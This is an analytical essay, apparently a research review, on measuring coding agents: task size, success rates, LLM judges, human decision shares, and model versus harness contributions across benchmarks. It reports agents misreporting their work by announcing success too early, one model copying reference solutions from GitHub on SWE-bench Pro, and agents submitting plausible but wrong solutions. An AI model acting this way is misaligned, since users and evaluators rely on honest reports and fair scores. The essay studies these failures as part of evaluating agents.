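*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to measure the size of single requests. A model estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request made by a sample of Codex users. The sample was 0.1% of the individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests estimated to take an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. OpenAI describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

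A figure for users who made at least one such request will rise if people simply make more requests. If each request has probability *q* of being worth eight hours, the share of users with at least one among *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* fixed, users would have had to make about 14 times as many requests for the share to rise from 2.1% to 25.6%, but less than three times as many to produce the rise for one-hour requests. No single increase in activity can produce both changes, so if users are roughly alike, requests must have become longer. But the mix of users also changed, as the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't developers.

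Even an accurate estimate of a request's size doesn't measure what the agent accomplished. A request to "build me a replacement for our accounting software" counts as months of work even if the agent produces only a login page. A newcomer who doesn't know what is hard may ask for more than an expert would. Johnston and colleagues also found that the first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of work. They suggest that users begin with the broadest part of the job and then refine it, so users may still have a lot to do after making the large request.

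The average task seems to have grown much less than the eight-hour figure suggests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compared Claude Code sessions with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The two companies measured different users and different things, but their results are compatible. If someone who makes a hundred half-hour requests adds one worth ten hours, she counts toward OpenAI's 25.6%, but the average length of her requests rises by only about a fifth.

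Johnston and colleagues also argue that capability alone doesn't determine how people use agents, because usage differs among people with access to the same model. In one week in June, 89% of Codex users at OpenAI ran two or more agents at once at some point, compared with 33% of users at other organizations and 36% of individual users. OpenAI gives its staff training and unlimited use. They may also get new models early, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

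### How often the agents succeed

Anthropic measures whether its own staff's Claude Code sessions succeed, as well as what staff ask for. It sorts the sessions into four levels of difficulty, and the hardest level is open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A session counts as a success if a Claude judge decides that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On open-ended problems, Anthropic reports a success rate of 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one example, an upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting responsible and confirm a fix. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

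Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations in these rates. A better agent is the more likely explanation for most of the rise. A change in workload could in principle produce all of it, but Anthropic's staff would have had to move drastically toward easier problems at a time when they were handing Claude more of their work. Suppose Claude's success rate stayed at 90% on contained problems and 10% on sprawling ones. For its overall success rate to rise from 26% to 76%, contained problems would have to go from a fifth of the sessions to about five-sixths.

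It is harder to know how far to trust the judge, because a transcript includes the agent's own account of what it did, and that account is often wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions from public repositories and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported its work, for instance by announcing success too early. These figures include only problems that developers noticed and raised. If a developer misses a problem, or fixes the code in an editor without telling the agent, the transcript contains no correction and a judge may well call the session a success.

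LLM judges can also report problems that don't exist. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to list the episodes and then check each against the conversation, which removed 46% of them. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes. Tang and colleagues also found that such episodes became less common over time, which would be encouraging if developers were still checking as carefully as before.

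Code repositories can show what happened after the conversation. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) linked almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers to the code they committed. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, and people deleted most of the rest. Users also interrupted the agent or objected to its output after about half of their messages to Claude Code. Tang and colleagues used some of the same sessions, so the two studies aren't independent.

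The success rate depends heavily on the definition:

| Sessions | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff, open-ended problems | Claude judges that the agent clearly succeeded without corrections | 76% |
| Anthropic's users, intermediate or better at the task | At least partial success | 91–92% |
| The same users | Success with hard evidence, such as a matching commit or passing tests | 28–33% |
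| Baumann and colleagues, all sessions | An LLM judge's rating of at least 50 out of 100 | 87.5% |

The second and third rows describe the same sessions. Requiring hard evidence, such as a commit or a test, cuts the rate by about two-thirds. This requirement is probably too strict, because an agent can explain code well without producing either. Missing sessions could also inflate the average rating. Baumann and colleagues report an average of 73.2, but they calculate that it would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned without being captured and deserved a zero.

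Their data also show something like a trend toward full delegation. The share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. In these sessions, 65% of the agents' code survived, compared with 56% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the agents may have done better or the users may have checked the code less closely. The fully delegated sessions introduced about three times as many detectable security flaws per line as the mixed ones, which is some reason to think the users checked less closely.

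### What people still decide

A session can succeed because the person did the difficult thinking, so Anthropic studied who makes which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In the faulty export example, the developer decides that the old test is wrong and that the last row belongs in the file, while Claude decides which function to change.

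An agent that does eight hours of work from someone else's plan has shown less ability than one that does the same work given only a goal. Anthropic found that Claude took about 8 actions per message when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. If people did a smaller share of the planning on tasks of the same size and the success rate held steady, that would be good evidence that the agent had become more capable.

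Success also depended on the user's expertise at the task, which Sonnet rated. Sessions by novices had hard evidence of success 15% of the time, about half the rate for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of the others. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, so differences in the tasks users chose probably don't fully explain the gap. However, Sonnet inferred expertise from the same transcripts, partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so some users may have been rated as novices because their sessions went badly.

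If the link is real, a company's success rate can rise because its staff learn to give better instructions or because struggling users stop using agents. Occupation mattered much less. People in software occupations had hard evidence of success in 34% of the sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else.

The study excludes Claude Code runs that a program starts with no person present, so the 70% describes only people who were there to make decisions. Anthropic says the excluded runs make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use, and they may include much of the most complete delegation.

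### Developers before and after adopting Claude Code

Repositories can also show how people's work changes when they start using an agent. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub for 28 months. Claude Code normally adds Claude as a co-author of the changes it commits, so they dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code by the first such commit. They compared developers who had adopted it with later adopters who hadn't started using it yet. They identified the programming languages each developer used from the 57 million files the developers had changed.

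In the month of adoption, developers used 2.5 more languages than expected, compared with an earlier average of 0.9 a month, which is low because it includes months with no public activity. They had not used about 1.2 of the languages before in the period studied. They also made 35 more commits than expected, compared with an earlier average of 11. The effects then shrank quickly. The number of extra languages fell to 1.2 after one month and 0.7 after two, and the number of extra commits fell to 12.

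Based on these numbers, agents seem to let people deliver work they would otherwise have avoided. A delegation share doesn't measure this. For example, a Python programmer who has an agent write a small program in Rust, a language she doesn't know, is taking on a new kind of task. Developers who had previously used few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who had used many. Quispe and Xu predicted this, since people with a narrow range have more unfamiliar languages to try. They do not claim that anyone learned to write the new languages without an agent.

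Quispe and Xu also avoid claiming that Claude Code caused the change. A programmer may have decided to build something in Rust and then installed Claude Code for help. Her first commit with Claude and her first commit in Rust would then fall in the same month, regardless of how much the agent contributed. When Quispe and Xu removed every commit that listed Claude as a co-author, about two-thirds of the increase in languages remained. They take this as evidence that they weren't merely counting the agent's output, but we would also expect this result if people had begun new projects and were doing much of the work themselves.

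The study compares people who had adopted Claude Code with people who hadn't at the same time, when both groups could have used the same models. The difference between them therefore comes from starting to use an agent, or from whatever led people to start, rather than from an improvement in the agent. Similarly, when many developers adopt a tool at once, their combined delegation share can rise sharply even if the tool hasn't improved.

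### Whether size and success are better measures

Task size and success are more useful together than separately. For example, a developer might have 20 day-long tasks each quarter. In spring she delegates the five easiest to check, and agents complete four. In autumn she delegates 15, and they complete nine. Her delegation share for these tasks triples from 25% to 75%, while the success rate falls from 80% to 60%. Agents complete just over twice as many tasks as before, so the share alone exaggerates the change in what they did for her, and the success rate alone makes them look worse.

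A more informative measure is the fraction of all her day-long tasks, including those she kept, that agents completed. That fraction rose from 20% to 45%. Each figure is a minimum for the share agents could have completed at the time with her instructions, because they might also have completed some of the tasks she did herself. The share she delegated is not a minimum, because it includes tasks the agents failed.

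A higher minimum doesn't prove that the agents improved. The spring agents might also have completed nine tasks if she had given them 15. But a developer whose trust in agents grows will usually start to delegate tasks that suit them less well, which should lower the success rate if nothing else changes. If tasks get larger and the success rate also rises, growing trust is a poor explanation. Better agents, better instructions, or a shift toward kinds of work that are easier for agents would explain it.

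Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions comes closest to showing this combination. Over the seven months, the success rate of sessions that produced code rose while the estimated value of the average task increased by 27%, with the same model judging sessions throughout. The figures for Anthropic's own staff also count against the idea that people were just slow to notice what Claude could do. In November 2025, staff were already trying it on open-ended problems, and about three-quarters of those sessions were unsuccessful.

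Transcripts don't include the tasks that people chose to do themselves. As METR points out, people mostly use AI where they expect it to succeed, so a high success rate in transcripts doesn't show how well it would do on other tasks. A single impressive result is still evidence that an agent can do that task. To find out how agents would do on the tasks its developers didn't delegate, a company could have agents attempt a random sample of them.

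## Separating gains in the model from gains in the harness

Suppose a company has agents attempt a random sample of its developers' tasks in spring and again in autumn, and the success rate rises from 30% to 80%. The agents have improved at that work, but the company probably installed a new model and dozens of harness updates in between. Karpathy credited the models for his switch to agents, while Brockman has said that an agent is no longer just about the model. To find out how much the new model and the harness updates each contributed, the company would have to test them separately.

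### What a harness controls

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*, that run in a loop around the model:

context = *C*(state)

response = model(context)

new state = *U*(state, response)

The state includes the conversation so far, the files and the remaining budget. *C* selects what the model sees, *U* carries out the model's response and records the result, and *T* determines when the loop stops. Everything except the response can therefore change while the model stays the same. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, identifies 12 dimensions on which harnesses differ.

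Instructions are the simplest part of the harness to change. If the harness adds to every request a note on where the project keeps its tests and how to run them, the developer with the faulty export has less to explain, and the agent makes fewer wrong guesses.

Tools determine what the agent can find out. With a browser, it can click the export button and count the rows itself. But more tools don't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

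The harness also manages the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Old search results and test logs can fill it during a long task. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran one model on 169 SWE-bench tasks with a deliberately small window. One configuration of the harness kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened older tool results and stepped in when the model kept repeating itself. The model solved 43 tasks with the first configuration and 72 with the second. This increase was no longer statistically significant when Lewis grouped the tasks by project, but a similar increase on another benchmark was significant.

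Rules for retrying and stopping can matter just as much. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that the OpenCode harness did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With one model, 34 of 447 attempts ended that way, and all but one failed. With the same model, Claude Code hit its own limit in 52 attempts but almost always prompted the model to continue.

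Finally, the harness affects how easily the developer can review the result, for instance by showing the old and new spreadsheets side by side and marking the rows that changed.

Some of these changes raise the agent's success rate, *p*, in the rule *p* > *a*/*H*, and others cut *a*, the time the developer spends instructing and checking the agent. For the developer whose tasks have break-even points of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the delegation share from 20% to 80% and saves her 14% of her time. Cutting *a* by a quarter, with *p* still at 0.5, increases the share by the same amount but saves her 8.5% of her time.

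The share alone can't show which of the two happened. Measuring *p* and *a* directly wouldn't identify the cause either, because a better harness can also raise *p*, and a better model can lower *a* by writing code that is easier to check.

### Old and new models in old and new harnesses

The direct way to separate the two is to run both models in both harnesses on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend this as the minimum design, with the same task order, computing environment and scoring throughout. For the company whose success rate rose from 30% to 80%, the results might be:

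| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% |
| New model | 50% | 80% |

If the company changes the model first, the model adds 20 points and the harness then adds 30. If it changes the harness first, the harness adds 10 points and the model then adds 40. The model's contribution is therefore 20 or 40 points, depending on the order.

This happens because the two changes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Here the interaction is 80 − 50 − 40 + 30 = 20 points. Averaging the two orders would credit the model with 30 points and the harness with 20, but this is only a convention for dividing 20 points that neither change would have produced alone. The answer is clearer for a specific decision. A company that already has both would lose 40 points by going back to the old model. If it has the old harness and buys only the new model, it should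 expect to gain 20.

An interaction between the model and the harness can have an even larger effect on delegation. If most of a developer's tasks have a break-even reliability of 0.6, she won't delegate them with only the new harness (0.4) or only the new model (0.5), but she will with both (0.8). The share of tasks she delegates jumps only when both change, so it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the jump the model caused.

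Testing every model in one standard harness makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses. Willison makes this point about a SWE-bench leaderboard that uses the same instructions for every model.

Interactions between model and harness are likely when a company trains the model in a particular harness, because training reinforces the commands that lead to success with that harness's tools. A model trained with a tool that edits files by line number may produce more failed edits in a harness whose tool expects the exact text to replace. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that developers reportedly optimize some models, including Claude, for specific harnesses. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as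 29 points in another, while the models they were based on varied far less.

The interaction between model and harness can also be negative. A reminder to run the tests adds nothing once a newer model runs them anyway, and some help may hinder the model. METR describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan and found only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution instead of trying another approach, perhaps to avoid reopening items it had already ticked off.

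### One model's scores on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness, so changing the harness seems to have mattered about twice as much as choosing a different leading model.

But the two scores don't come from a single controlled test. The 45.9% is from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while an April chart from the software company Quesma (2026) labels the 55.4% as self-reported. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 51.4% for the same model in Terminus-2, a harness that provides little more than a command line, and quotes 51.6% as Anthropic's reported result. A very simple harness thus came within about 4 points of the score for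 Claude Code.

The benchmark was also unreliable. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They found that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of those when it couldn't reach the site. Some harnesses make it easier than others to search the web, so a difference in scores between two harnesses can partly reflect access to the answers.

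### Comparisons that keep the model fixed

METR measures most time horizons in its own general-purpose harnesses, and some people suspected that these understated the models' abilities. METR therefore measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It also measured GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which calls the model several times to suggest and rate actions before carrying one out.

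To see whether the differences could be chance, METR repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Codex may therefore have been slightly worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, in case it had been running out, but the result barely changed. It warns that the versions it tested were "still rough around the edges" and that small changes might have improved them moderately.

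In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and most of the gaps were too small to distinguish from zero. Token use differed far more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, each solved task took about 28,000 tokens in the Goose harness and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many.

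A 40-fold difference may hardly matter if tokens are cheap. At a dollar per million tokens, OpenCode would cost $1.12 more per solved task, which is less than a developer on $80 an hour earns in a minute. But someone whose subscription has a token limit could get only a fortieth as many tasks done with OpenCode before reaching it.

The harnesses also tended to fail in different ways. OpenHands-SDK submitted plausible but wrong solutions in 6 runs with one model and 8 with the other, while Vats and Golev recorded no such failures for Goose or OpenCode. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode both had a 50% success rate with Qwen 3.6 Plus, but a developer would have to check the work from OpenHands-SDK more carefully. Two harnesses can therefore have the same *p* but different values of *a*.

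Several other experiments found larger gaps:

- Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran three models in seven harnesses on 350 real software issues and repeated every run three times.
- Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks, once each.
- Zhang and colleagues built three harnesses, from a minimal one to one that checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. They tested three models on 100 tasks, twice each.
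- *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three harnesses with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, using four models and 58 chains of tasks.

| Experiment | Gap between harnesses with the same model |
|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 0 to 8 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10 points for two models, 24 for the third |
| Yao and colleagues | 5 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39 for the tenth |
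| Zhang and colleagues | 8.5 points for two models, 13 for the third |
| *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* | 0 to 29 points below the minimal harness |
| Liu and Han, about 445 tasks | 2 to 9 points, depending on the model |
| Lewis | 17 points with a small context window, near zero with a large one |

The figures for Yao and colleagues are average scores with partial credit, and the others are success rates.

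### Why the results differ

Chance explains some of the gaps. Agents behave somewhat differently each time, so Liu and Han reran the same model in the same harness. A rerun typically changed the outcome on 13% of 45 hard tasks. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. A test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Reliably detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 445 tasks, and Vats and Golev had only 50.

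Chance can't explain a gap of 24 points over 350 tasks and three runs. Zheng and colleagues also show that scores can depend heavily on how a harness is connected to a benchmark. With the same model and harness, the success rate was 19.3% when the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file in a strict format, and 71.2% when it could edit the files and the benchmark collected the changes. In the first setup, 69% of the patches couldn't be applied, often because of details such as a wrong line number. A low score can therefore mean that the testers connected the harness badly. Zheng and colleagues used the better setup to compare seven harnesses, so this doesn't explain the 24-point gap, but it may explain some large gaps elsewhere.

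A harness also matters more when the model runs into a limit. The gap Lewis found almost disappeared when the context window was about 13 times as large, because the full conversation then usually fitted.

Weaker models seem to depend more on the harness. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B scored between 26% and 65% depending on the harness, while the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 66% and 73%. The Center for AI Safety similarly found that the advantage of Codex over Terminus-2 was 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the newer GPT-5.4. The harness still matters for strong models, since the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol got full credit varied by 9 points between harnesses.

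The measured gain from a harness can depend on which harness it is compared with. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports from a public leaderboard that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex. METR compared Codex with Triframe, which is much more elaborate than mini-SWE-agent, and this may explain why its result for the same model seems to contradict the leaderboard scores.

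Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance in scores between harnesses in their experiment was 7.8 times the variance between models. But they deliberately chose models with similar leaderboard scores, and their minimal harness couldn't retry a failed command. On another benchmark, which Liu and Han cite, scores differed by up to 4.9 points among five harnesses with the same model, and by up to 16.8 points among twelve models in the same harness. These results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to leading models of similar ability. The factor of 7.8 doesn't apply when someone compares an old model with a much better one, as they do when asking whether agents improved over a year.

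The best harness also depends on the model. Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex on scientific work and found that neither was consistently better across four models. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code had at most a small lead with Opus 5.5, which is made by the same company, so training a model for one harness doesn't always give that harness a large advantage.

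For strong models in well-connected commercial harnesses, the difference in success rate is usually less than 10 points and often too small to detect. But none of these experiments timed a person instructing an agent or checking its work. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tests have no user. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering to do more, but no user was there to respond. A harness could save developers a lot of time, and lead them to delegate much more, without raising its score on any of these benchmarks.

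### What changed around December 2025

That winter, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December and a version of GPT-5.2 for Codex a week later. Anthropic had released Claude Code 2.0 at the end of September, and released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November with an improved planning mode for Claude Code. Smaller harness updates are almost continuous. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five open-source harnesses, including Codex, averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. A developer who compared early November with late December was probably using a new model in a changed harness, so her delegation share can't show which one made the difference.

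The best evidence about the models comes from METR's time horizons. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and Opus 4.5 had one of about five hours. Opus 4.5 reached a horizon that long in ReAct, so the improvement didn't depend on Claude Code. METR also tried Claude Code with two earlier models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and saw no major improvement over its own harnesses. These results resemble the four-cell comparison, with a large effect from the model and little from Claude Code, but METR compared Claude Code with other harnesses rather than with earlier versions of Claude Code.

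Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, in an old version of Claude Code, released on 1 September 2025, and it passed 34 of 45 hard tasks. In a release from about a year later, it passed 35 or 36. So a much stronger model did about as well in a harness from before the December shift as in the current one. The old release also cost less than half as much per task, because it didn't turn on the model's extended reasoning by default.

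This fills in the new model's row of the table, but the other row requires a model from the summer of 2025. Such a model might have gained more from a better harness, since weaker models tend to depend on the harness more. With only 45 tasks, Liu and Han can't rule out a difference of several points even for Opus 5. The missing row gets harder to fill as companies retire old models. DeepSeek withdrew one of the models Liu and Han were testing and began serving its successor under the same name.

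New models probably account for most of the rise that winter in what agents could complete on their own. Their contribution to the rise in delegation is much less certain. Estimating it would require knowing how long developers spent instructing and checking agents before and after, which neither METR nor Liu and Han measured.

### Whether users can tell what changed

Developers' impressions are a poor guide to whether the model or the harness has changed. Many harnesses update automatically, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues write that users often report worse results after an update but usually blame the model. They link to complaints about Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, and attribute a "quality cliff" reported in Codex to a harness change. These complaints can't establish that only the harness had changed.

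Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 releases of a harness called Qwen Code with one fixed model, so changes in the model could not explain differences between releases. Versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5 came out a day apart and both solved 26% of the tasks, but version 0.1.5 used 52% more tokens. A user who paid by the token or had a usage limit might well have noticed the increase, and could easily have blamed the model. Over all 35 releases, the success rate showed no significant trend, while token use per task rose by more than 70% between the earliest and latest versions.

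If people blame the model when a harness gets worse, they may also credit the model when a harness gets better. This is a reason to be cautious about Karpathy's explanation, even though METR's results point in the same direction.

### Users who get better at delegating

Developers were also gaining experience with agents that winter. A developer who has used an agent for months learns to name the relevant file and describe the correct result, so the agent succeeds more often. She also learns which results need a close look and which she can check in a minute.

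Small improvements like these can raise the share of tasks she delegates. Suppose her better instructions raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.55 and practice cuts *a* by a tenth. The break-even point for the middle group of tasks then falls from 0.6 to 0.54, just below the new success rate, so she starts to delegate those tasks too.

| What changes | *p* | Break-even points | Delegation share | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
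| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 20% | 4% |
| Better model | 0.70 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 80% | 14% |
| Better harness | 0.50 | 0.225, 0.45, 0.60 | 80% | 8.5% |
| More skilled user | 0.55 | 0.27, 0.54, 0.72 | 80% | 6.2% |

Anthropic found hard evidence of success about half as often for novices as for other users. This suggests that skill matters, though Anthropic's judge inferred skill from the same sessions. addyo also credited the change partly to better working habits. These could have spread quickly that winter, because people who did well with agents posted their methods online and the holidays gave others time to try them.

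Adding the user's skill turns the four cells into eight, and the three changes can happen in six orders. Skill can also interact with the model and the harness. Knowing how to write a detailed specification helps little if the agent can't follow it, and a better agent may make the same specification unnecessary. A company also can't return its developers to their earlier level of skill to fill in the missing cells.

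A company could give experienced developers the old model and harness again for a week. If they still delegate 80% of their tasks, as they do with the new agent, what they have learned is enough to sustain that share without it. If they go back to the original 20%, learning alone wasn't enough. Some might delegate less because they resent losing the better tool, so the company should also record how often the old agent succeeds.

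Another approach is to compare developers in their first week of using an agent. Those who started in January 2026 had no more practice than those who started the previous October, so if the January group delegated more, their own practice can't be the reason. They might have had better advice, though, and people who adopt a tool later may differ from those who try it early.

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 randomly assigned each participant one of the models, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled on average. A company could extend this to harnesses by randomly assigning each developer one of the four combinations of model and harness for a few weeks and recording what she delegates, how long she spends on it and how often the agent succeeds. It would have to run the experiment when the new model comes out and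 keep that model from half its staff during the experiment.

### When the difference matters

One could object that nobody uses a model without a harness, so any usefulness belongs to the combination. Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes the agents people use, but reply that a comparison between models still has to isolate what the model contributes. The objection is right for a developer deciding whether to delegate a bug. She needs to know how often her agent succeeds and how long she will spend checking its work, and it doesn't matter to her whether last month's improvement came from the model or the harness.

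It does matter to anyone who wants to apply her experience elsewhere. Suppose a bank has to use its own harness for security reasons, and that harness performs like the old one in the four-cell table. If the bank buys the new model expecting the 80% success rate that other companies report, it will get 50%.

The distinction also affects how long a measurement of a model stays valid. A model with a 30% success rate when a company tests it at release may reach 40% after someone writes a better harness. If people can download the model, they can all get that improvement without any new training. Testing a model once, in one harness, can therefore underestimate what people will later do with it.

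Forecasts also depend on why delegation increased. If developers delegate more because a new display lets them check results faster, the agent still fails at every task it failed at before, so the increase is no reason to expect the agent to handle longer or harder tasks soon.
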